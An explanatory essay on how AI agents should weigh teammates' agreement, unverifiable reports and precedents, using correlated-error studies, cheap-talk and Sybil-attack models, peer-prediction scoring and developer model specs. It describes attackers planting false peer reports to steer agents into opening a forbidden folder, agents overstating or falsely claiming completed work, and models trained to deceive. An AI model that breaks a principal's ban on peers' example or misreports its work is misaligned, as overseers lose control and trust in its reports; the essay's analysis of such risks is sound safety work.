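Agents can also agree without seeing each other's work. Two agents that run on the same model have the same training and much the same blind spots, which makes them correlated sources: they tend to be right or wrong together. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the information lost this way. If each of n agents votes and any two votes have correlation r, their average is as variable as the average of this many independent votes:

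n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of independent votes in a group of correlated ones. The average of n independent votes, each right with probability p, has variance p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between every pair of votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and dividing n by the same factor gives the effective number. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

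The effective number describes how much an average varies, but the strength of a unanimous vote as evidence depends on the pattern of shared errors. For example, agents might all share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, which gives any two of them a correlation of 0.5. If each is right 70% of the time, three agents who all favour B multiply the odds on B by 3.2, compared with 12.7 if they were independent. Ten who all favour B multiply the odds by only 2.4, barely more than a single agent would. The larger group provides weaker evidence because ten independent judgments would seldom all agree, so unanimity suggests a shared one.

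Actual copies of a model are often more alike than this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge, ten times each, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the main set of items, a model's ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. They collected 2.5 million answers from fifteen open-weight models before the agents had communicated. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which made thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error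 of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74 to 79% if the answers had been independent and had no shared bias on any question. Three rounds of discussion brought the copies' answers much closer together but did not reduce their shared error, so agreement that agents reach through discussion does not show that they have corrected it.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

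A team that mixes models from several companies can still make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

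*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern among models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right more than 90% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller and much less accurate models had a correlation of only 0.21.

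Adding weaker models can thus make a panel more diverse without making it more reliable. The three leading models reached 93% accuracy by majority vote. A panel of eleven, made up of six leading models and five smaller ones, had an effective size of 3.8 but reached only 91.5%. On a harder set of safety judgments, the mixed panel scored higher, 71% to 68%. To benefit from diversity, agents need competent peers that make different mistakes.

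In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. The full panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best single member was 71.8% accurate.

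| Source | Who answered | Error correlation | Number of answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | One open-weight model, repeatedly | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different open-weight models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and Martinez | One open-weight model, repeatedly | 0.50 to 0.93 | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
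| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five smaller models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

Other kinds of question produce similar results, though the figures vary with the task and the rows aren't strictly comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

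Models can share errors for reasons other than shared training. Some questions are harder, some answer keys contain mistakes, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that one wrong option may be so tempting that unrelated models would choose it too. These explanations seem to cover only part of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the smaller models' errors, the correlation among leading models barely changed on one of their two question sets and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Kohli attributes less than a seventh of the panel's shortfall on the main task to shared difficulty. The cause matters to somebody building a more diverse team, but much less to an agent that has just received a unanimous answer. The agent can't tell whether the question is one of the misleading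 ones, on which its peers will agree and be wrong.

A more serious limit on these numbers is that the models in all of these studies answered the same question from the same material, whereas agents on a team often have different evidence. Correlation between copies is a reason to discount their agreement about how to interpret a file they have all read, but a much weaker reason to discount one copy's statement about a file that only it has opened. An agent may also be a copy itself, so if a peer running on the same model reaches the same conclusion from the same file, their agreement adds little to the agent's own judgment.

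### Keeping agents' evidence separate

One remedy for cascades is to keep early choices hidden. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a group may do better if nobody sees the first n choices until all n individuals have decided. Sgroi (2002) studies this idea in *Optimizing Information in the Herd* and calls the early deciders "guinea pigs". Suppose a hundred agents must each choose a spreadsheet, using checks that are right 70% of the time. If they choose one after another in the open, about 75 of them will be right on average. If the first eleven choose unobserved and the rest follow the majority of those eleven, about 90 will be right. The first eleven get no help from anyone, so the arrangement is worthwhile only when enough agents choose later and benefit, whereas in a team of twelve only one would.

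A milder version is to have each agent record its own answer before it reads anyone else's. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down an answer first made far fewer errors under pressure from a wrong majority. The group can also choose the order in which agents decide. Others tend to copy a well-informed agent, so Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate agents to decide first and the most accurate last, when they can still overturn a mistake. Some military courts similarly have the lowest-ranking officer vote first.

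Secrecy prevents copying, but it can't make copies of one model independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation of 0.906 in answers that the agents gave before any contact. Mixing models helps a little. In the same study, teams of five models with similar accuracy made 6.6% less error than teams of copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model. Whether models come from different companies is a poor guide to which ones to mix. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family as Qwen auditors did. Hossain and colleagues recommend that developers measure shared errors directly, on a small set of examples with trusted answers, before deciding how much weight to give a group's agreement.

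The other remedy is to pass on evidence instead of conclusions. In the cascade model, if agents could see earlier signals rather than earlier choices, they would learn of a check that went against the crowd even when the agent who ran it followed the crowd. Two wrong checks at the start would no longer settle the group's choice, because two right ones would restore even odds and a third would tip the group towards the correct file. An agent can therefore do what its teammates did and still report that its own check pointed the other way. "I used version B because two others had, but its March total doesn't match the bank statement" is more useful to the next reader than "I also used B".

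Such a report also prevents double counting if it separates what the sender found from what the sender had read. The next agent can then count each finding once, however many messages repeat it, and can see that three teammates who cite the same bank statement have only one source between them. This works only as well as the reports are honest and accurate, because an agent can misdescribe a finding as easily as a conclusion. But a reader with access to the file can at least check a specific finding, such as a total on a named page.

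## The view that a report nobody can check is worth little

An agent that reads "your teammates all used version B" has only the sender's claim, whereas agents in a cascade see what others chose. The sender could have written the same thing whatever the teammates did, so on this view the claim deserves little weight, and more claims from the same source may add nothing.

### How doubt about the sender weakens a report

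In the earlier example of the two versions of the revenue spreadsheet, a teammate runs a check that is right with probability p and uses the version it favours. The agent doesn't see this choice, but receives a message that the teammate used B. With probability r, the message honestly reports the teammate's choice. Otherwise, the sender would have written "B" whichever version the teammate used, perhaps because of a bug or because somebody wants the agent to use B.

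If B is correct, the agent receives this message with probability rp + 1 − r. If B is wrong, it does so with probability r(1 − p) + 1 − r. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore

(rp + 1 − r) / (r(1 − p) + 1 − r)

When the teammate's check is right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio of its report is 2.33 if the sender is certainly honest, 1.31 if it has a 50% chance of being honest, and 1.04 if it has a 10% chance. An agent whose own check is right 90% of the time should defer to three independent teammates who disagree with it if it can see what they did. If it has only their messages, each with a separate 50% chance of being honest, it should defer only when at least nine disagree with it, or at least 53 if that chance is 10%.

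A better-informed teammate hardly changes this. Even if its check never fails, the ratio is only 1/(1 − r), so a message that is honest half the time can at most double the odds, however conclusive the proof it describes. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, gives a similar example in which someone draws a ball from one of two boxes and reports its colour, but lies whenever a die lands on six. Seeing the ball would multiply the odds on one of the boxes by about 13, while hearing the report multiplies them by 3.8. It also notes that this kind of doubt weakens one strong piece of evidence more than it weakens many small, independent pieces.

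An r of one half is not especially pessimistic, since the rate of false claims of complete review that Smyth and colleagues found corresponds to an r of about 0.47.

Under the same formula, a message can still be informative when r is low. If dishonest senders always write "B", a message that the teammate used A must be honest, so it multiplies the odds on A by the full 2.33 even when r is 0.1. In a channel full of claims that teammates opened a forbidden folder, the rare message from a teammate saying it decided not to may be the most informative. This depends on knowing which claim the dishonest senders make, and an attacker who wanted the folder left shut would send false messages saying that teammates had decided not to open it.

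### When more agreement makes a claim weaker

Often a single source supplies all the reports. A lead agent summarises what ten teammates did, or a handover note lists them. If the source is honest as a whole with probability r, and otherwise makes up every report in favour of B, then n unanimous reports have a likelihood ratio of

(r × p^n + 1 − r) / (r × (1 − p)^n + 1 − r)

The table gives this ratio for teammates whose checks are right 70% of the time.

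| Chance that the source is honest | 1 report | 2 reports | 3 reports | 5 reports | 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.33 | 5.44 | 12.7 | 69 | 4,784 |
| 99% | 2.29 | 5.00 | 9.5 | 14.2 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 1.97 | 2.99 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 1.03 |

If a source has a 50% chance of being honest, ten unanimous reports from it are weaker evidence than one. Ten real checks of this accuracy would all favour B less than 3% of the time even if B were correct, whereas a source that invents its reports produces unanimous ones every time. After ten such reports, the chance that the source is honest falls from 50% to 1.4%. Correlated errors among real checks also make unanimity weaker evidence, but here the extra reports are mostly evidence about the source's honesty.

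Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. They used an experiment in which witnesses picked the real culprit 52% of the time, and estimated that a witness would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups were biased, and that 90% of witnesses in those line-ups would choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

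Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. A dissenting vote was some assurance that the proceedings were not rigged. In the spreadsheet example, a source that passes on nine reports for B and one for A can't be the kind that always writes "B", so the odds on B rise by a factor of 879. The test will catch a broken tool or a careless forger, but a sender who knows about it can invent a dissenter, so an agent shouldn't take one dissenting report as proof of honesty.

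The decline in confidence also depends on how a bad source behaves. Gunn and colleagues note that if a faulty test is still slightly informative, confidence falls at first and eventually rises again as results accumulate. If faults are more common when one answer is true, a long unanimous run eventually becomes evidence for that answer. This matters when somebody may be trying to deceive the agent. For example, if the source is two-thirds likely to be dishonest when B is wrong and one-third likely when B is right, ten unanimous reports for B cut the odds on B roughly in half.

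### Cheap talk

How honest a sender is likely to be depends partly on what it wants. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still convey information, and that they can convey more when the sender and receiver want similar things.

In the standard example, a teammate knows what share m of a computing budget its job needs, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent grants a share y and wants y to equal m, so its payoff is −(y − m)². The teammate wants b more than it needs, so its payoff is −(y − m − b)². Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) apply the same payoffs to a manager who wants to invest more than the shareholders would.

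With a bias b of 0.1, the teammate cannot credibly report an exact number. If the agent believed it, a teammate that needed 0.4 would ask for 0.5. If the agent responded by subtracting 0.1 from every request, the teammate would add 0.2, and so on. A vaguer message can survive. Let the teammate say only "a little" or "a lot", depending on whether its need is below or above some cut-off c. The agent then grants the average need in each case, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. A teammate exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share it would like, c + b, has to lie halfway between the two grants. This gives

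c = 1/2 − 2b

For b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the agent grants 0.15 or 0.65. The messages reduce the agent's root-mean-square error from 0.29 to 0.18. Three different messages are possible only when b is below 1/12. At b = 1/4 the cut-off reaches zero, so every teammate would say "a lot", and the agent should ignore the message and grant half the budget. For larger b, no message is informative, even though the agent and the teammate still agree that larger jobs should get more.

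When the sender's and receiver's interests are directly opposed, the game has no informative outcome, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Much the same problem arises when a sender wants the agent to open a folder regardless of what is in it. The sender will choose whichever message is most likely to get the folder opened, so an agent that understands this has no reason to respond to one message more than to another.

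Cheap talk between teammates that work for the same principal should often be informative, because their interests are close. This limits the third view, whose argument is much stronger against a message from a stranger or a claim that benefits the sender. But an agent often can't tell how biased the sender is. A sender can also be biased without planning to deceive. If training rewarded models for reporting success, they would overstate what they had done, much as the teammate in the example overstates its needs.

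The situation changes when the sender can attach evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, which go back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In those models a sender may withhold information but cannot lie, and withholding tends to backfire. A teammate with excellent test results will attach them, so the agent can infer that a teammate who attaches nothing has less than excellent results. A teammate with merely good results then gains by attaching them too, and the same reasoning applies down the scale until only the worst results stay hidden. The agent can therefore treat a missing attachment as a sign of bad results if it knows that the teammate has the results and could easily attach them. A missing attachment means much less if the teammate had no such records.

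### True reports that mislead

Honest senders can still give a false picture if only some of them write. Suppose ten teammates each choose between versions A and B using a check that is right 70% of the time, and only those who choose B post a message. The agent finds three posts, all true. If it counts only the posts, it multiplies the odds on B by 12.7. But if it knows that ten teammates ran the check, it can infer that seven checks favoured A, which makes the odds about 30 to 1 against B.

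An agent often doesn't know how many others considered an action and decided against it without saying so. In a large group, the fact that one agent did something is almost no evidence that it was sensible. If each of 300 agents independently has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will make it. A report that "an agent has already done this" is therefore at most 1.05 times as likely if the action is sensible as it is if the action is a mistake.

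People also report selectively. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) observe in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that people who rate products and sellers may withhold bad reviews because they want to be nice or fear retaliation.

Rumours combine selective reporting with copying. *The Economics of Rumours* (Banerjee, 1993) models people who hear about an investment only because somebody before them invested. Only the first person finds out whether the investment is good or bad. A fraction q of people can invest at no cost and do so either way, while the others need a good return. The first person therefore always invests if the return is good, and invests with probability q if it is bad. Hearing the rumour is therefore evidence for a good investment, with a likelihood ratio of 1/q, or 4 if a quarter of people have no costs. If that is enough to persuade the second person, it persuades everyone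 after them. The thousandth person to hear the rumour has the same evidence as the second, even though a thousand investors sound more convincing than one.

Ohio State University's notes on *The Economics of Rumours* work through two variants. In one, everyone has the chance to invest anyway and sees only whether the previous person did. Eventually someone with no costs invests without knowing anything, and the people after them copy. With the same q, the likelihood ratio is 4 after one investor, 1.31 after five and 1.06 after ten, if everyone in the chain has been copying.

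In the other variant, a rumour spreads faster as more people invest. Good news then travels quickly, so a person who hears it late should be suspicious. An agent that was in the channel all along, but only hears near the end of a project that "everyone uses this shortcut", has some reason for the same suspicion.

### One sender with many names

Ten messages under ten names may all come from one sender. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) defines a Sybil attack as one participant in a network presenting itself as many. It shows that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

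Cryptographic keys don't solve the problem, because one participant can make a hundred of them. A key only makes an identity hard to forge and lets others recognise it later. Even if every claimed participant had to solve a computational puzzle at the same time, one with twenty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could still pass as twenty. If the puzzles come one after another, a single participant can pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers is no safer, since once there are enough false members to vouch for a newcomer by themselves, they can admit as many more as they like.

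The complete solution is an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, that in practice somebody has to assign identities by hand or in person, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen ones. A company that starts its own team of agents is well placed to do this because it knows how many it started, but nobody does it for comments on a public web page.

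An agent that can't rule out a Sybil attack should treat all the messages as possibly coming from one source. The table above then applies, with r as the chance that the names are real and the reports honest. A 1% chance that one dishonest sender wrote all ten messages reduces their combined likelihood ratio from 4,784 to 3.8.

### Records, reputations and spot checks

Defenders of peer reports reply that these weaknesses are reasons to change how agents report. The most direct change is to keep a record that the reporting agent can't edit. A complete and reliable log of which version each teammate used brings r close to 1, and each entry is again worth 2.33. A signed message is much less useful, because the signature confirms only who sent it.

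A sender's track record can replace a log for each new claim. Suppose an agent checks five of a sender's earlier messages about which version a teammate used, and all five are accurate. An honest sender would always pass this test, while one that always wrote "B" would pass one time in 32 if its teammates had used each version equally often. Passing raises the chance that the sender is honest from 50% to 97%, and the ratio for its next report from 1.31 to 2.2.

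Judging a report by the sender's past accuracy assumes that the next report will be as reliable as the earlier ones. A sender can be accurate about small matters and lie when the stakes are high, or escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Agents that start each job with no memory of earlier ones also need somebody else to keep the record.

Spot checks can discourage lies as well as detect them. If a sender gains G from a successful lie and loses L when caught, lying is worse than honesty on average once the chance of a check exceeds G/(G + L). When the loss is 19 times the gain, checking one message in twenty is just enough to remove the advantage of lying. Spot checks don't deter a sender with nothing to lose, such as an anonymous one.

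### Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

Sometimes a report can only be compared with another report. Rewarding agreement, the obvious rule, encourages people to say what they expect others to say. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Users have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A user who has a bad experience still thinks the next user has a 54% chance of a good one. If rewarded for matching the next report, that user will claim to have had a good experience.

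Their remedy, the peer-prediction method, uses each report to forecast another person's report and rewards the accuracy of the forecast. In one example, a report of a bad experience implies a 54% chance that the next report is good, while a report of a good one implies 71%. A user who had a bad experience believes the 54% forecast is right. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the next person's actual report, that user expects −0.69 from reporting honestly and −0.75 from lying. Honesty is therefore the best choice if the other person is also honest, and the designer can scale up the rewards to outweigh a conflict of interest of known size.

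The calculation requires the designer to know how often good and bad products produce good experiences. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this requirement by also asking each person to predict how others will answer, then rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Researchers tested it by showing people brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and asking which they recognised. According to *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

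A weakness of these methods is that they reward people for coordinating. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. The students could all base their grades on length and agree perfectly without reading the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that no general method that uses only the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward. Copies of one model seem especially prone to this kind of agreement, since they are likely to notice the same superficial features.

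A simpler scheme did better in their analysis. A trusted grader marks a small share of the essays, and students earn more for agreeing with that grader on those essays and a fixed reward for the rest. This makes honest grading each student's best choice whatever the others do, and it needs fewer trusted grades than the peer-prediction methods they examined. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that one expert may still cost much more than several ordinary workers, and proposes a scale for measuring how much checking a peer-prediction method can replace.

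An AI agent has no use for money, but developers can train it on the same scores. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each model's answer by how much it helped a separate, weaker model predict the other models' answers. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training on these scores recovered most of the loss, even though they came from a model about sixty times smaller. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In tests of how well each method could tell honest models from deceptive ones, direct judges did worse than random guessing when the models were 5 to 20 times their size.

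Their theorems show that a single model gains nothing by deceiving when the others are honest, but they do not cover models that collude. The method also needs several participants with information about the same question. That is easy to arrange for an exam question but often impossible for a claim about what one agent did. If only one teammate has opened the folder, there is no second report to compare with its account of the contents. The agent could look for itself, but its principal has told it not to open the folder.

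## The view that what peers do gives no permission

Suppose a reliable log shows that both teammates opened the folder and that it held exactly the figures the summary needs. The agent now knows that the report is true and that the folder is useful. On the fourth view, it should still leave the folder shut, because its principal told it to stay out and has not withdrawn that instruction.

On this view, a ban binds because the principal imposed it, so it ends when the principal or someone with the principal's authority lifts it, or when a time limit the principal set runs out. Teammates can't end it by opening the folder. At most, their doing so is evidence that the principal has already lifted it, and that evidence may be weak. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the principal has lifted the ban for the whole team. The teammates would open the folder 80% of the time if the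 ban had been lifted, and 20% of the time if it hadn't, since they might have a different task or their own permission. That likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance to only 17%.

People who hold this view can disagree about what the agent should do if that chance were much higher. A moderate version lets the agent act once it is sure enough, given the stakes. A stricter version requires the agent to hear from the principal before doing anything the principal has explicitly forbidden, however strong the indirect evidence.

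### What people do and what people approve of

The word "norm" can refer to either common conduct or permitted conduct. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), by the psychologists Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren, therefore distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence people by giving evidence of what is likely to be sensible or effective, while injunctive norms do so through the prospect of approval or disapproval.

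In one experiment, people returning to their cars in a parking garage found a handbill on the windscreen. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or scattered litter in it. On the way to the car, each person met a confederate who either dropped a handbill or simply walked past. In the littered garage, 32% of people dropped their own handbill when the confederate had walked past, and 54% did so when the confederate had littered. In the clean garage, the confederate's littering reduced the figure from 14% to 6%. The researchers argued that a person dropping litter draws attention to the state of the floor, and so to what most people there do. People's behaviour varied this much even though nobody had changed the rules about litter.

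An agent doesn't get permission from either kind of norm. Even if all its teammates open the folder and think that opening it is fine, neither their conduct nor their approval authorizes the agent to open it.

### Why agents should not accept precedents as permission

If an agent treats "others do it" as permission, anyone who can get it to read a message can grant it permissions. Someone who writes a web page or an email could then lift a ban that the principal imposed.

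Checking a report against a log gives only limited protection. Suppose an attacker posts a false report that an agent has opened a folder. One credulous agent believes the report and opens the folder, which makes the report true. A more careful agent then checks the log and finds a genuine entry. If the careful agent accepts genuine precedents as permission, the attacker has steered both agents with one false report.

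The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose 300 agents share a ban, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking it by mistake. If they ignore one another's conduct, about three will break it on average. If a single precedent is enough to persuade the rest, there is a 95% chance that at least one agent sets it by mistake, so about 285 will break the ban on average. Requiring more precedents reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If each agent waits until five others have broken the ban, there is still an 18% chance that all of them break it.

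Copies of one model may all break the ban without seeing each other do it. An argument that persuades one copy that the ban doesn't apply is likely to persuade the other copies that read the same messages. If 300 copies always decided alike and had a 1% chance of error, all of them would break the ban 1% of the time, and none would the rest of the time. The average would still be three, but the harm may be much greater. A server that can handle unauthorised requests from three agents may fail under requests from 300.

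"Two others have already opened the folder, so one more makes no difference" is a poor argument if every copy will find it convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory partly for situations like this. Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, summarises it as treating one's decision as the output of a fixed function and asking which output would have the best results. A copy that reasoned this way would ask what would happen if every copy in its position opened the folder. The practical point doesn't depend on accepting the theory, because a developer who trains a model to accept or reject precedents is choosing for all the copies at once.

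A group may also fail to object to a mistake that every member has noticed. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of n members avoids a loss v if at least one of them objects, but objecting costs the objector c, perhaps in time or in friction with the team. Let s be the probability that each member stays silent. A member is indifferent between objecting and waiting when the cost of objecting equals the expected loss from waiting, which is v multiplied by the probability that all the others stay silent. So c = v × s^(n − 1), and the probability that nobody objects is

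s^n = (c/v)^(n/(n − 1))

If objecting harms an agent a fifth as much as the loss it prevents, the chance that no one objects is 4% in a pair of agents, 17% in a group of ten, and almost 20% in a group of 300. An objection is less likely in a larger group because each member relies more on the others.

Agents that care about their principal's loss rather than their own convenience should do better than this, but they can still go wrong if each takes the others' silence as a sign that there is nothing to object to. An agent that checks its own instructions avoids this mistake, and its refusal may help its teammates too. In Asch's line experiment, a single partner who answered truthfully cut subjects' errors to a quarter of what they were without one.

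All these arguments concern the best general policy for agents. They don't show that the teammates were wrong to open the folder, or that this agent would do harm by following them. Someone who accepts the policy has to accept that it will sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful that its principal would have gladly allowed.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by the authority of their source (OpenAI, 2025). Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer of an application and the user, and then by guidelines, which context is enough to override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. A peer's message will often reach an agent as a tool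 output or a quotation, and any instruction in it then has no authority unless somebody at a higher level has delegated authority to that source.

OpenAI also tells its models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level principles. This rules out the subtler argument that so many teammates have opened the folder that the ban can't have been meant seriously. But the ranking applies only to instructions, and "both teammates opened the folder" is a factual claim. The ranking doesn't help the agent decide how far to believe that claim, or whether it is a reason to check with the principal.

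OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. He also notes a new rule that models should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that isn't allowed to open the folder therefore shouldn't ask a teammate to open it and read out the figures.

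Two other changes deal with what a model may infer when nobody has told it what to do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default of following relevant social norms, which gives some weight to what other people do and could conceivably be extended to what other agents do. But according to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new text also provides that a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A model can therefore follow common practice on matters its instructions leave open, such as where to save a file, but can't treat that practice as permission to do something its instructions prohibit.

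OpenAI's reasons for relying on a ranking apply well to agents that watch their peers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI observes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. Likewise, an agent that sees a teammate open a folder can't see the instructions the teammate was following. OpenAI also argues that training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would require it to judge moral questions on everyone's behalf. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes, so the Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants, not of what its agents do.

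Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), takes a similar position on instructions. It recognises three kinds of principal for the company's Claude models: Anthropic itself, operators who build products with Claude, and users. Another AI agent can be a principal if it occupies one of these roles, as when a main agent directs a subagent. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, but need not follow them. It should also not help other AIs, including copies of itself, to behave unsafely.

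Claude's constitution does discuss instructions from other agents, so *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* goes too far when it says that the document "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". Mowshowitz identifies a narrower gap. The constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, which would bear directly on how a copy should choose when it expects other copies to choose the same way.

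### When others' conduct changes the best action

What others do can change which action is best, even when it reveals nothing new about the world. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis gave the example of a telephone call that cuts out while both people want to keep talking. If both ring back they get an engaged tone, and if both wait nothing happens, so each should ring back only if the other waits. Any settled practice, such as the original caller ringing back, solves the problem, and each person has reason to follow it as long as the other does. Lewis called such a practice a convention.

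Agents often face problems like this. Suppose a team can store dates in format A or format B, and x is the share of an agent's teammates who use B. If the agent uses A, it gains 1 − x from matching teammates and another 0.2 because A is slightly easier to read. If it uses B, it gains x. It should therefore switch to B when x is greater than 1.2 − x, which happens when more than 60% of its teammates use B. Copying is harmless here because the agent is trying to match its teammates, not learn from them. Even an unverifiable message can be trustworthy, since a teammate who wants a match has no reason to lie about its format.

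The fourth view is compatible with all of this when the principal has left the choice open, but it is harder to defend when the principal has not. Suppose the principal told the agent to use date format A, and everyone else has since moved to B. Every date the agent adds now corrupts the shared file, which the principal presumably never intended. Yet the agent can usually stop adding dates and ask. A ban is easier to keep than an order to act, because an agent can comply with a ban by doing nothing. The coordination objection is therefore strongest when an agent can't safely suspend a required action, as when a driver has been told to keep left on a road where everyone else keeps right and can't stop in the middle to wait for new instructions.

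Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) makes a related point about rules of fairness and cooperation. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too. So someone who pays into a shared fund because everybody else does isn't being inconsistent if they stop when the others stop.

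A principal's instruction may depend on others' compliance even if nobody says so. Suppose a news organisation tells its agent not to publish a company's results before noon, because all the outlets that received them early have agreed to wait. At ten o'clock, four rivals publish. The agreement has collapsed, and the agent's restraint no longer protects anything. This is perhaps the clearest case in which peers' conduct affects whether a rule still has a point. But the editor may still want to keep the promise to preserve the company's goodwill, or may face penalties that the rivals don't. The editor urgently needs to know that the rivals have published, but whether to publish is still the editor's decision.

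### Practice as evidence of what a principal wants

Instructions are never complete, so people who join a team learn much of what their employer wants by watching colleagues. If every colleague rounds figures to the nearest thousand, a new member should probably do the same. An agent that ignored established practice would be of little use because it would have to ask about every detail.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, the customs of a trade can help interpret a contract or supply a missing term. But if a custom and an express term can't be reconciled, the express term prevails. OpenAI takes much the same position on preferences that a model infers from context.

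Under the Code, a party can also give up a term by its own conduct. If one party repeatedly departs from a contract, and the other knows this, has a chance to object and accepts it, the acceptance can count as a waiver. The evidence is the conduct of the party the term protects, which in the case of the folder is the principal.

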